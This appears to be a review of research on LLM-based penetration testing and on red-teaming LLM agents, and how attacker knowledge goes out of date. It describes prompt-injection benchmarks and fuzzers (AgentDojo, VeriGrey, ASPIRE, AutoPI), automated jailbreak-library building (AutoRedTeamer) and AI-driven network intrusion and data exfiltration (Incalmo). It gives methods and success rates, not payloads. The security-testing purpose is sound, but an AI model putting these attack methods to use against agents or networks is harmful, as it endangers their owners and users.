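*MazeRunner* (2026), a paper on automated penetration testing, describes classical planning and attack graphs as inherently brittle against real targets whose inner workings the tester can't see, because they need rigid descriptions. CheckMate, which Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) present in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, is designed to keep the planner but use less rigid descriptions. They developed it after testing existing systems on 120 containers from Vulhub, a public collection of deliberately vulnerable software.

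Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, outperformed every specialised system it was compared with when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. But it often dropped a half-finished approach for another, and it wrote its own probing commands when thousands of ready-made scanning templates existed.

CheckMate has a library of predefined actions, including scans and existing exploit modules. Each has preconditions, effects and a command with blanks for details such as the target's address. The program repeats four steps:

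1. The planner works out which actions it can reach from the known facts, and lists the first step towards each.
2. A language model picks one step from the list.
3. An LLM agent carries it out, using the prepared command.
4. If the effect was unknown beforehand, a language model reads the output and translates it into new facts for the planner. Simple rules handle output that already has a fixed format.

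The tester therefore doesn't need to know in advance which software a scan will find. But a misreading can still do lasting damage, because the published procedure never withdraws a fact once it has added it. This resembles the monotonicity assumption in older attack graphs.

In 88% of its attempts, CheckMate obtained an interactive command line on the target. Wang, Shi and colleagues report a success rate more than 20% better than Claude Code's. They compared cost and time on 20 tasks that both systems could complete, and also measured how consistently each system performed when it repeated a task three times:

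| | CheckMate | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per task | $0.68 | about $1.45 |
| Average time per task | 7.75 minutes | about 17 minutes |
| Tasks solved in all three runs | 100% | 75% |
| Variation in cost (standard deviation / mean) | 0.129 | 0.451 |

### Which part of CheckMate earned the gain?

CheckMate adds both a library of actions and a planner, and Wang, Shi and colleagues never tested either alone. They instead compared CheckMate with two extended versions of Claude Code, one that could search descriptions of more than 14,000 modules, scripts and templates, and one that kept a structured plan in a file. CheckMate had the lowest median cost and time over 20 tasks, with three runs each. But every system, including plain Claude Code, obtained a command line at least once, so the comparison covers only efficiency and doesn't show whether the planner or the library produced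 CheckMate's higher success rate.

Long-range planning probably contributed less than CheckMate's design suggests. The Vulhub targets simulate weaknesses in single applications, so they need few steps. In the published example, CheckMate needed three steps, while Claude Code took 26, many of which were repeated scans and abandoned attempts. The language model also chose each action, while the planner tracked the facts and limited the choice to actions that fitted them.

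That filtering doesn't require a planner. *ZERO-APT* (2026) describes a library of 775 actions with preconditions and effects, which its program matches with a table lookup. A separate planner may still help with longer chains. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gave LLM agents tasks with hidden PDDL models and found little evidence that prompting strategies or agent designs make them competent planners.

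The experiment is also weak evidence about brittleness. Vulhub reproduces published vulnerabilities, and CheckMate's library draws on public tools for exploiting them, so the supplied knowledge often fits the target. Measuring brittleness would require removing the module that fits each target and checking whether CheckMate then did worse than plain Claude Code.

### Six frameworks without their knowledge bases

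Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, did remove supplied knowledge. They tested 13 open-source penetration-testing frameworks and two plain coding agents on 22 web challenges from XBOW, a set of original exercises written to keep known solutions out of the models' training data. A run succeeds if the program finds a hidden string. Every program ran on DeepSeek-V3.2 and tried each challenge twice. A success earned two points on the nine easy challenges, three on the nine medium ones and five on the four hard ones, so the maximum was

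2 × (9 × 2 + 9 × 3 + 4 × 5) = 130.

The coding agents had only a terminal and a short prompt. Kimi CLI scored 72 and Claude Code 69. Four specialised frameworks scored higher, up to 88, and nine scored lower, down to 18. Peng and colleagues attribute the lower scores partly to restrictive procedures. One framework, for example, made the model test each idea through a Python script and recorded only that an attempt was "blocked", while the plain coding agent saw the website's full error message.

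Six frameworks had knowledge bases, and Peng and colleagues ran them again without these. The numbers of successful runs follow from the scores:

| Framework | Score with knowledge base | Score without | Successful runs with, of 44 | Successful runs without, of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 84 | 34 | 32 |
| LuaN1ao | 83 | 90 | 30 | 32 |
| XBow-Competition | 77 | 71 | 30 | 28 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 55 | 61 | 23 | 25 |
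| H-Pentest | 48 | 49 | 20 | 20 |
| Cruiser | 42 | 57 | 17 | 24 |

Peng and colleagues report that Cruiser, LuaN1ao and CyberStrikeAI improved markedly. But LuaN1ao's seven-point gain comes from one more success on an easy challenge and one more on a hard one. A gain or loss of two runs in 44 could easily be chance, and only Cruiser changed by more than that. Replacing the language model mattered more than removing any of the knowledge bases. With Claude Opus 4.6, XBow-Competition's score rose from 77 to 99 and CTFSOLVER's from 88 to 106.

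The run logs are better evidence that advice can mislead. Cruiser's knowledge base contained example passwords, and the agent relied on them so heavily that it got stuck at simple login pages. Without the examples, it found the right username and password by itself. In another challenge, CTFSOLVER and XBow-Competition retrieved advice about forging login tokens, although the solution was in a web form. Both eventually dropped the idea, but XBow-Competition spent a long time on it first.

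Advice can mislead the tester even when it is about the correct type of weakness. In one challenge, a framework retrieved notes on the correct type, but they didn't cover the unusual variant it faced. When the advice in the notes failed, the model concluded that the weakness must be of another type.

The agents also rarely consulted their knowledge bases. LuaN1ao did so in 22 of 44 runs, and lookups never exceeded 1.8% of its tool calls in a run. Cruiser did so in only nine runs. If the knowledge base affected Cruiser only through these lookups, it could explain the whole gain only if it caused at least seven of those nine runs to fail. Chance may therefore have contributed to Cruiser's improvement as well.

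Stored knowledge clearly helped in one challenge, where the target was a version of the Apache web server with a published vulnerability. In 30 runs, the 15 programs identified the vulnerability 25 times but exploited it only eight times. CTFSOLVER had a working script for this vulnerability and ran its stored scripts against every page it found, without the model having to call them. It succeeded in both runs with the knowledge base and in neither run without it. An unsuitable script just fails, but unsuitable advice can keep the model pursuing the wrong approach for many steps.

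In *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found much larger benefits from a knowledge base of verified exploit templates. On 50 vulnerabilities, the templates raised the exploitation success rate of all five frameworks. Rates ranged from 48% to 66% without the templates and from 62% to 90% with them. CyberStrikeAI, which had done slightly better without its own knowledge base in Peng and colleagues' experiment, rose from 58% to 80%. But if an agent failed to identify the vulnerability, the test program supplied the correct identifier before the exploitation stage. The agents therefore had little opportunity to look up the wrong entry, so the results show how much templates help when they match the vulnerability.

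### Failures that more knowledge can't fix

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identified 28 systems, found ten that met its criteria, and tested five. It analyzed the records of 200 failed runs, 40 per system, and divided the failures into two groups. In 42% of the failures, the agent had a sound idea but lacked a tool, used it incorrectly or lacked some knowledge. In the other 58%, the agent had what it needed but forgot earlier findings, committed to one approach too soon, explored for too long or failed to connect the steps.

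The share of failures that better tools resolve depends on the length of the attack. On the XBOW challenges, which typically take one to three steps, better tools resolved 68% of failures. On GOAD, a simulated company network with five hosts, attacks take five to ten steps, and 79% of failures persisted.

Deng and colleagues then developed PentestGPT v2 and added its components one at a time, using GPT-5.2:

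| Configuration | XBOW, of 104 tasks | Machines fully controlled, of 13 | GOAD hosts, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal and simple prompt | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| + tools and knowledge | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| + planning | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| + memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Tools and knowledge helped most on short tasks and not at all on GOAD, where planning and memory each added one host. Five hosts is a very small sample, and adding the components in a different order might have changed how much each one appeared to contribute.

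The planner scores each possible line of attack by its difficulty:

difficulty = 0.3 H + 0.3 (1 − E) + 0.2 C + 0.2 (1 − S).

H is the estimated distance to the goal compared with other lines of attack, E is the strength of the evidence, C is the share of the model's context already in use, and S is the success rate so far on this line of attack. All four range from 0 to 1. The program gathers more information when the score is above 0.6 and attacks when it is below 0.3. It abandons the line of attack if the score stays above 0.8 after three attempts.

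On one machine, retrieved documentation helped PentestGPT v2 only after its planner had changed approach. The original PentestGPT tried to crack a password 47 times and never tried another approach. PentestGPT v2 looked for another way in after repeated failures, then retrieved documentation that explained a flaw in the password check.

The same rule caused PentestGPT v2 to fail on a machine where the way in was an undocumented game protocol, which it abandoned after three failed attempts. Suppose the distance looks maximal (H = 1), the evidence is speculative (E = 0.3), the context is 70% full and the success rate is 0.2 after the three failures. The difficulty is then 0.3 + 0.21 + 0.14 + 0.16 = 0.81, so the program gives up. Knowledge about strategy can be as brittle as knowledge about techniques, since a rule for avoiding dead ends may also rule out anything unfamiliar.

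Specialised expertise had a similar drawback in Cochise, a system designed for company networks like GOAD. With GPT-5, it compromised two GOAD hosts, while each of the other four systems compromised one. But it compromised only four of the 13 individual machines, while the others compromised seven or eight. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong et al., 2026) reviewed 81 papers and concluded that the gains from such specialised frameworks remain largely confined to narrow kinds of task.

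### Do the results conflict?

Supplied expertise apparently helped CheckMate but hurt Cruiser. The two experiments used different language models, and CheckMate was tested on published vulnerabilities while Cruiser was tested on original challenges. They also supplied the knowledge differently. CheckMate offered the model actions whose preconditions matched the known facts, while Cruiser retrieved text that resembled the model's query.

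The difference between planning structure and retrieved facts doesn't fully explain when expertise misleads. The GOAD results support the idea that planning structure helps, but in Peng and colleagues' experiment, the two systems with the lowest scores, 18 and 27, were PentestGPT, which organised its plan as a tree, and VulnBot, which used a graph. VulnBot moves through fixed phases, so it doesn't later recover what it missed while gathering information. The verified templates show that retrieved facts don't always mislead.

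The results fit better with the view that knowledge helps when the program checks whether it applies, or when a mismatch has little effect. CheckMate's preconditions check this, and CTFSOLVER's scripts limit the effect of a mismatch. Text similarity does neither, because an entry can closely resemble the question and still be false for the target. This is still a hypothesis, because no experiment varied only the form of the knowledge.

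A decisive experiment would use the same language model, targets and budget, and supply the same expertise in different forms:

- no supplied expertise;
- text that the model retrieves by similarity;
- actions filtered by their preconditions, from which the model chooses;
- the same actions with a planner that can chain them.

Each version with expertise would run with a complete library, with the fitting entry removed, and with that entry replaced by a plausible but wrong one. This would measure s<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>+</sub> and s<sub>−</sub> directly. The targets should require between one and ten steps. If planning itself helps, the planner's lead over the simple filter should grow with the number of steps.

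### How far the lesson carries over to LLM agents

An owner testing an LLM agent can avoid some of these mistakes. The web challenges revealed little about the software behind them, but the owner knows which tools the agent has and so has less need to guess whether the office assistant can create public links.

Knowledge of techniques is harder to check, because the same planted text may work in one run and fail in the next. If a technique works in 20% of attempts, a rule that discards techniques after three failed attempts in a row has a 51% chance of discarding it after the first three.

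Planning should also matter more in longer attacks, such as the twelve-step chains in X-AgentRed, while knowledge of techniques should matter most for goals that take one or two tool calls. This is an inference from results on networks, which may not carry over to LLM agents.

A tester can limit the harm from bad advice by reserving attempts for a search that ignores it. In the earlier example with 20 attempts, reserving ten would keep the chance of success at 65% or more, provided each of those ten still had a 10% chance.

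*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) describes a program that collects general ideas for attacking LLM agents and reuses them on new cases. One component checks whether each attack worked for the supposed reason. Without that check, the attack success rate on unseen cases against Claude Code fell from 75.6% to 56.7% with one model, from 71.1% to 53.3% with another and from 85.6% to 66.7% with a third. Keeping ideas after a single success, without confirming them on other cases, lowered the rates by only about two to four points.

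When an attack combines techniques, such as an invented deadline and a fake tool result, the program can easily misjudge why the attack worked. If only the fake tool result worked, the program might still store advice about deadlines and apply it to agents that ignore them.

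## How quickly does encoded expertise go out of date?

Attacker knowledge can lose its value because the target changes or because the attacker does. A model update may stop one planted email from working on the office assistant while similar emails still succeed. A new rule in the sharing tool may close a planned route without changing how the model responds to planted text. Help with writing commands, by contrast, becomes unnecessary once the attacking model can write them itself. These layers of expertise age for different reasons:

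| Layer | Example | What makes it obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| Exact attack text | an email that has worked before | a model update or a new filter |
| Technique | imitating a trusted source | training that covers most ways of doing it |
| Map of the target's tools | the sharing tool accepts outside addresses | a new tool, permission or setting |
| Aid for the attacking model | one ready-made operation in place of many commands | a model that can do the same work unaided |

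### Patches and model updates

A software exploit stops working on one system at a time, as owners install the patch. In 2017, attackers entered the credit bureau Equifax through a software flaw that had been public for two months (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025, *Incalmo*). If owners patched a tenth of the remaining vulnerable systems each week, 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or 39%, of the original number would still be vulnerable after nine weeks. One breach doesn't show how long exploits usually last, but a gradual decline like this is a good reason for network testers to keep old exploits in their libraries.

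A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so a single update can block an attack for every user at once. Anyone who downloads an open model such as Qwen3.6-35B keeps the same weights, with the same weaknesses, until they replace them. A stored attack text is therefore of little use without a record of the exact model version it worked on. Because hosted models can change or disappear, Damianakis and Psounis recorded versions and dates in their AutoPI experiments and released every generated injection so that others can score it again.

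### One attack text on four models

Several research teams have run AgentDojo's standard attack, whose wording has stayed essentially the same:

| Model behind the agent | Success rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.7% | the original 629 scenarios |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% | a different team's setup |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 10.4% | 946 scenarios of the later version |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.1% | 97 sampled scenarios |

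If a success rate falls from s<sub>0</sub> to s<sub>1</sub> in t months, and always by the same proportion per month, its half-life is

h = t / log<sub>2</sub>(s<sub>0</sub> / s<sub>1</sub>).

If the two newest models are 24 months newer than GPT-4o-mini, the half-life is about 15 months using the Qwen result and 8 months using the Claude result. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini came out two months apart, in May and July 2024, and their rates give a half-life of three months. These estimates can't all be right, because they describe the same text. GPT-4o-mini is a smaller and cheaper model than GPT-4o, so the difference in their rates reflects the different models and test setups, not two months of ageing.

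Model families differ just as widely in their vulnerability to attack at a single point in time. He et al. ran ASPIRE on AgentDojo against two recent models, using GPT-5.6-luna as the attacking model for both. ASPIRE succeeded in 25.9% of tests on Gemini-3.7-Flash and 58.8% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

AgentDojo has also changed since its first version, gaining 320 scenarios that are all in the office workspace. The standard attack succeeded in only about 3 of 560 workspace scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B. With the original mix of settings, the attack's overall success rate on that model would be about 15% instead of 10.4%, provided the added scenarios are no harder than the old workspace ones. The Claude figure is based on only four successes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 10%.

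A low rate can also come from a poor fit. The same text failed completely on IPI Arena, although Qwen3.6-35B was the target there too.

### Old fuzzers on a new Gemini

Comparing two models from one family removes some of these differences. VeriGrey and similar fuzzers failed almost completely against Gemini-3.7-Flash, so He and colleagues checked them on an older relative, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which served as both target and attacker. The table shows the share of attacker goals that each program achieved:

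| Benchmark | Black-box fuzzer | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 49.6% | 67.8% |
| AgentDyn | 44.1% | 67.5% |

VeriGrey's rate of at most 0.7% on Gemini-3.7-Flash is a share of tests, not of goals, so it isn't directly comparable with the table. But if He and colleagues kept VeriGrey's usual budget of 100 runs for about 8.7 goals, that rate would mean at most about 8% of the goals were achieved, so the change of measure would not explain the fall from 67.8%. A weaker attacker is also unlikely to explain it, because the attacks on the new model came from newer models, including Gemini-3.7-Flash itself.

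The check also shows how much a measured rate can differ even when the encoded expertise has not aged. Zhang and colleagues, who developed VeriGrey, had measured a rate of 47.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 20 points lower than the rate He and colleagues found. Much of this gap arises because He and colleagues gave AgentDojo's four settings equal weight. Weighting the settings by their number of scenarios instead lowers VeriGrey's rate to about 52% and the black-box fuzzer's from 49.6% to 34%, close to the 36.8% in the original study.

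Both fuzzers write new texts, so more than a stock of texts had become outdated. Their starting templates, rewriting instructions and fixed user requests were together inadequate against the new model. That model was still vulnerable to ASPIRE, which could also choose the goal and write the user's request.

Measuring half-life properly would require replaying a fixed set of attack texts against each dated version of one model, with the same tools, settings and number of attempts. As a control, testers would also develop new attacks for each version with a constant amount of effort. If the old texts' success rate falls from 40% to 10% while that of new attacks stays at 60%, the texts have gone out of date. If both rates fall together, the model has become harder to attack in general. CAISI made this kind of comparison, but only at a single date, when it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet against both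 existing attacks and ones developed for that model.

### Do techniques last longer than their wording?

In AutoPI's experiments on Qwen3.6-35B, rewritten versions of AgentDojo's standard attack broke more than six times as many scenarios as the original wording, and nearly all the successful rewrites kept at least one of the original techniques. The wording had therefore lost more of its effectiveness than the techniques had, although the rewrites also had many more attempts. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the same procedure broke only two more of the 97 scenarios. Either the techniques have also become less effective on that model, or AutoPI's generator is not good enough to use them well.

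A technique's success can depend heavily on how well the attacker uses it. VeriGrey's strategy of linking the attacker's task to the user's own failed on Gemini-3.7-Flash, while the *Climbing the Hill* attacker often succeeded with much the same strategy on GPT-5.6-Terra. Because the targets differ, the results don't show how the strategy would do on Gemini with a more skilled attacker. But a tester who deleted the strategy after VeriGrey's failure would have lost one that still worked on GPT-5.6-Terra.

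A catalogue can keep a technique usable by storing a description of it from which a program writes new attacks, as AutoPI does. Damianakis and Psounis report that only about 3% of the lines in AutoPI's sweep on AgentDojo followed the catalogue's example with the attacker's goal swapped in. An outdated example therefore does limited damage as long as the technique described still works.

Retiring a technique takes much more evidence than adding one. A single success shows that it can work, but a tester needs 299 independent failures in a row to be 95% confident that its success rate is below 1%.

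Changes to the target can also make an attack more successful. When He et al. added Spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text, ASPIRE's success rate rose from 35.4% to 47.7% in the office workspace and from 32.6% to 41.9% in the daily-life setting. They suggest that the marks may help the model pick out the planted instructions, or that clear refusals lead ASPIRE to better attacks sooner. Each setting had at most 128 tests, so chance may account for part of the increase. Even so, it is safer to give a failing technique fewer attempts than to delete it.

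### Catalogues grow, but their entries rarely expire

Most changes recorded in the public catalogues are additions. In September 2025, MITRE ATLAS added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, for a total of 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, and renamed one. Nearly all the additions are techniques involving agents, such as planting false content in an agent's memory or sending data out through its tools. A tester still using the previous version would have lacked 15 of the 112 entries, or 13%.

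Two months later the catalogue had 84 techniques, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. Cunningham and Dotter count more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from the phase of MITRE's project that ended in April 2026. The figures probably overlap, so they can't be added together. MITRE has since moved to monthly releases.

OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications has only ten places, so a new entry can displace an old one. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes the last two revisions. The 2025 edition dropped model theft and added two risks: leakage of system prompts and weaknesses in the databases from which models retrieve text. The 2026 edition kept all ten categories but reordered eight and renamed one. That edition appeared on 4 August 2026, according to Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). OWASP published its separate list for agents in December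 2025.

None of these figures measures how quickly techniques stop working. Suppose a catalogue of 100 techniques gains 20 in a year. If all the old ones still work, the catalogue was incomplete, but nothing in it had expired. If it gains none and half its entries stop working, the catalogue stays the same. OWASP ranks risks by priority, so attackers may still be able to steal models after model theft drops off the list.

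The maturity levels in ATLAS also don't show whether a technique still works. The highest, "realized", means that an attacker has used the technique in a real incident, which remains true even if models later become resistant to it. To measure how quickly entries go out of date, someone would have to retest old ones on current models and record when each last worked.

ATT&CK, the older catalogue of attacks on computer networks, is mature but still changes. By MITRE's count, the April 2026 release had 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques in its section on company networks. It also split one tactic, defence evasion, in two. A test program that selects techniques by the old tactic needs a new mapping, even though the split doesn't affect whether any attack works. In October 2026, MITRE added techniques that involve AI and reinstated one for mobile phones that had last appeared in version 11,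 from 2022, so even a deliberate removal from a catalogue may not be final.

### Aids that a stronger model can do without

Incalmo, a toolkit from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, is a good example of an aid for the attacking model. In their first experiments, the researchers asked six language models to attack ten simulated company networks of 25 to 50 machines. A model had to get in, move from machine to machine and bring data out. Without the toolkit, no model completed an attack on any network, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted any data, a single file.

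With Incalmo, the model chooses a task, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and prepared programs turn that choice into the right commands. Models using Incalmo fully compromised five of the ten networks and partly compromised four more. All six models had at least partial success in a simulation of the Equifax breach. The supplied expertise fitted these tests unusually well, because the networks had no active defences and contained only known weaknesses, and the researchers had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind.

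Singer and colleagues later tested a newer version of Incalmo on 40 networks. They counted a network as a success if the attacker obtained at least one critical machine or set of data in any trial. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 networks with Incalmo. It succeeded on three with the best alternative, which gave it a command shell and a prompt written with the help of a security expert. Successful attacks with Incalmo took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

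In a subset of ten networks, models with only the shell and the expert's prompt carried out between 1% and 30% of the necessary tasks. They pursued irrelevant tasks, made mistakes in commands, relied on fragile ways of controlling captured machines, and filled their context with output. Incalmo addresses these failures by leaving the commands to specialised programs and storing the state of the network, an attack graph and the connections to captured machines outside the model's context. With it, even the small Claude Haiku 3.5 succeeded on most networks.

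MITRE's CALDERA, which has no language model to direct it, made little progress on the ten networks despite having more than 1,000 actions.

Anthropic then tried the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Equifax simulation with only a command shell and standard security tools. It completed the simulation in two of five trials, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet had stopped under the same conditions without finding the target machines. Incalmo still affected how much data was stolen. In the runs that Anthropic describes, Sonnet 4.5 took at least two database files without Incalmo, while the older model had taken all 48 with it.

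The toolkit's exploits had lost some of their value, because Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, recognised the software flaw and wrote a working exploit without looking anything up. The flaw was eight years old and well documented, so the model had probably learned about it in pretraining. Without the toolkit, Sonnet 4.5 still made no meaningful progress on five of nine simulated networks, but later models may need it on fewer.

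An outdated aid is harder to notice than an outdated text, which fails, because the aid keeps working and may only slow the model down or restrict it. Several of the penetration-testing frameworks that Peng and colleagues tested scored below a plain coding agent running on the same model, which the frameworks' scores alone would not have shown.

### Bringing in new attacks automatically

Software can already do much of the updating, but the layers need different kinds of work:

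| Layer | What a program can do | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| Exact attack text | write and test new texts for each model version | whether failure means resistance or a poor text |
| Technique | import published attacks and catalogue entries | attacks that nobody has published |
| Map of tools | read the current tool descriptions again | hidden conditions, and what the model decides to do |
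| Aid | compare runs with and without it | whether the trials are varied and numerous enough |

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRedTeamer*, automated the import of techniques for attacks on chat models. Their program starts with a small library and the papers behind it, then adds attacks in five steps:

1. It searches a database of academic papers for work on jailbreaks from the past year.
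2. A language model scores each paper for novelty, difference from the attacks already in the library, and reported success.
3. For the most promising papers, it writes proposals in a standard format. It also combines ideas from several papers into attacks that none of them describes.
4. It turns each proposal into code and tries it on a sample of harmful requests. If fewer than 30% succeed, it revises the code.
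5. It adds the attacks that pass to the library, along with their success rates, and updates these rates whenever it uses them.

The program started with four human-designed attacks and added eight more. Zhou, Wu and colleagues compared different sets of these attacks on Llama 3.1 70B, using requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The original four succeeded for 75% of requests, the added eight alone for 78%, and all twelve for 82%. The researchers also report 86% for all twelve in their text. On 240 requests, the gain from 75% to 82% is about 17 more successes. Adding the attacks took only 82 calls to a language model for each test case, compared with tens of thousands for the training stage of AutoDAN-Turbo, a rival that learns its own strategies.

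This shows that a program can extend a library without much human work. It doesn't show that the library stays current as models change, because the experiment did not follow it over successive model versions. The library's success rates offer some protection against ageing, since the program uses them to choose attacks and can move away from ones that have stopped working.

The 30% threshold becomes too strict as models improve. AgentDojo's standard attack would fall below it on both Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Haiku 5.5. A fixed threshold would also exclude the rarely successful techniques that gave AutoPI its lead in coverage. A tester could instead keep an attack if it succeeds in a few scenarios that the existing library has not broken, even if it works in only 2% of scenarios overall.

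Importing attacks from papers also takes time, because the program can't find an attack until someone has discovered and published it, and defenders can read the same paper. If a language model implements an attack badly, a low score may reflect a coding error rather than a weak technique. Zhou, Wu and colleagues leave the extension to agents for future work. To test agents, the program would also have to decide where to place the attack text and which tools it should reach.

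Libraries and attackers that learn from experience need a different kind of update. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that building PIMiner's strategy library takes about two GPU-hours and that training the *Climbing the Hill* attacker takes at least 78. AutoPI needs no training, and its users can load a new version of the catalogue without changing code. For network tests, CVE2AP can draft planning actions from the description of a newly published vulnerability.

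### When the tools change

An agent's owner can rebuild the map of its tools more easily than an outside attacker can, because the owner has the current tool descriptions. ASPIRE derives its first graph from these descriptions, and the owner can rerun that step whenever a developer adds a tool or changes a permission.

The work grows with the number of links to check. X-AgentRed's environment had 914 tools, which form 914 × 913 = 834,482 ordered pairs. If a share f of the tools changes, the share of pairs that involve at least one changed tool is about

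1 − (1 − f)<sup>2</sup>.

A change to 5% of the tools therefore affects nearly 10% of the pairs, or about 82,000. A language model can check many pairs in one call, and simple rules can exclude most of them, so far fewer calls may be needed. But a partial update is safe only if the program can identify which descriptions have changed. A service may also change its behaviour without changing its description. If the sharing tool starts to require the user's confirmation and nobody edits its description, a new graph will contain the old mistake.

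When an agent gets a new model, its tools and the links between them stay the same, but earlier test results on those links may no longer hold. ASPIRE may have marked a route as blocked because the old model refused to follow it, and the new model may behave differently. An owner should keep the recorded tools and links but reset such routes to "untested". ASPIRE's strategy memory can remain as a starting point, since the program weakens lessons that new evidence contradicts.

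Retesting the routes costs more than reading descriptions because the agent has to run. He and colleagues put the cost of ASPIRE's search at $0.23 to $2.00 per confirmed vulnerability, depending on the attacking model and the benchmark. With Gemini-3.7-Flash as the attacker, it was $0.51 on AgentDojo and $2.00 on AgentDyn. If those two prices bracket the average cost of finding each of ASPIRE's 96 distinct vulnerabilities, searching all seven settings again would cost about $50 to $190. That makes the search cheap enough to repeat after every major model update, though it would cost more for an agent with hundreds of tools.

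The aids need their own test whenever the attacking model changes. The owner can run the new model with and without each aid on the same tasks and drop any aid that no longer helps. Five trials per condition, as in Anthropic's Equifax test, are too few. If the model succeeded in all five trials with the aid and in two of five without it, a difference at least that large would still arise by chance about one time in six.
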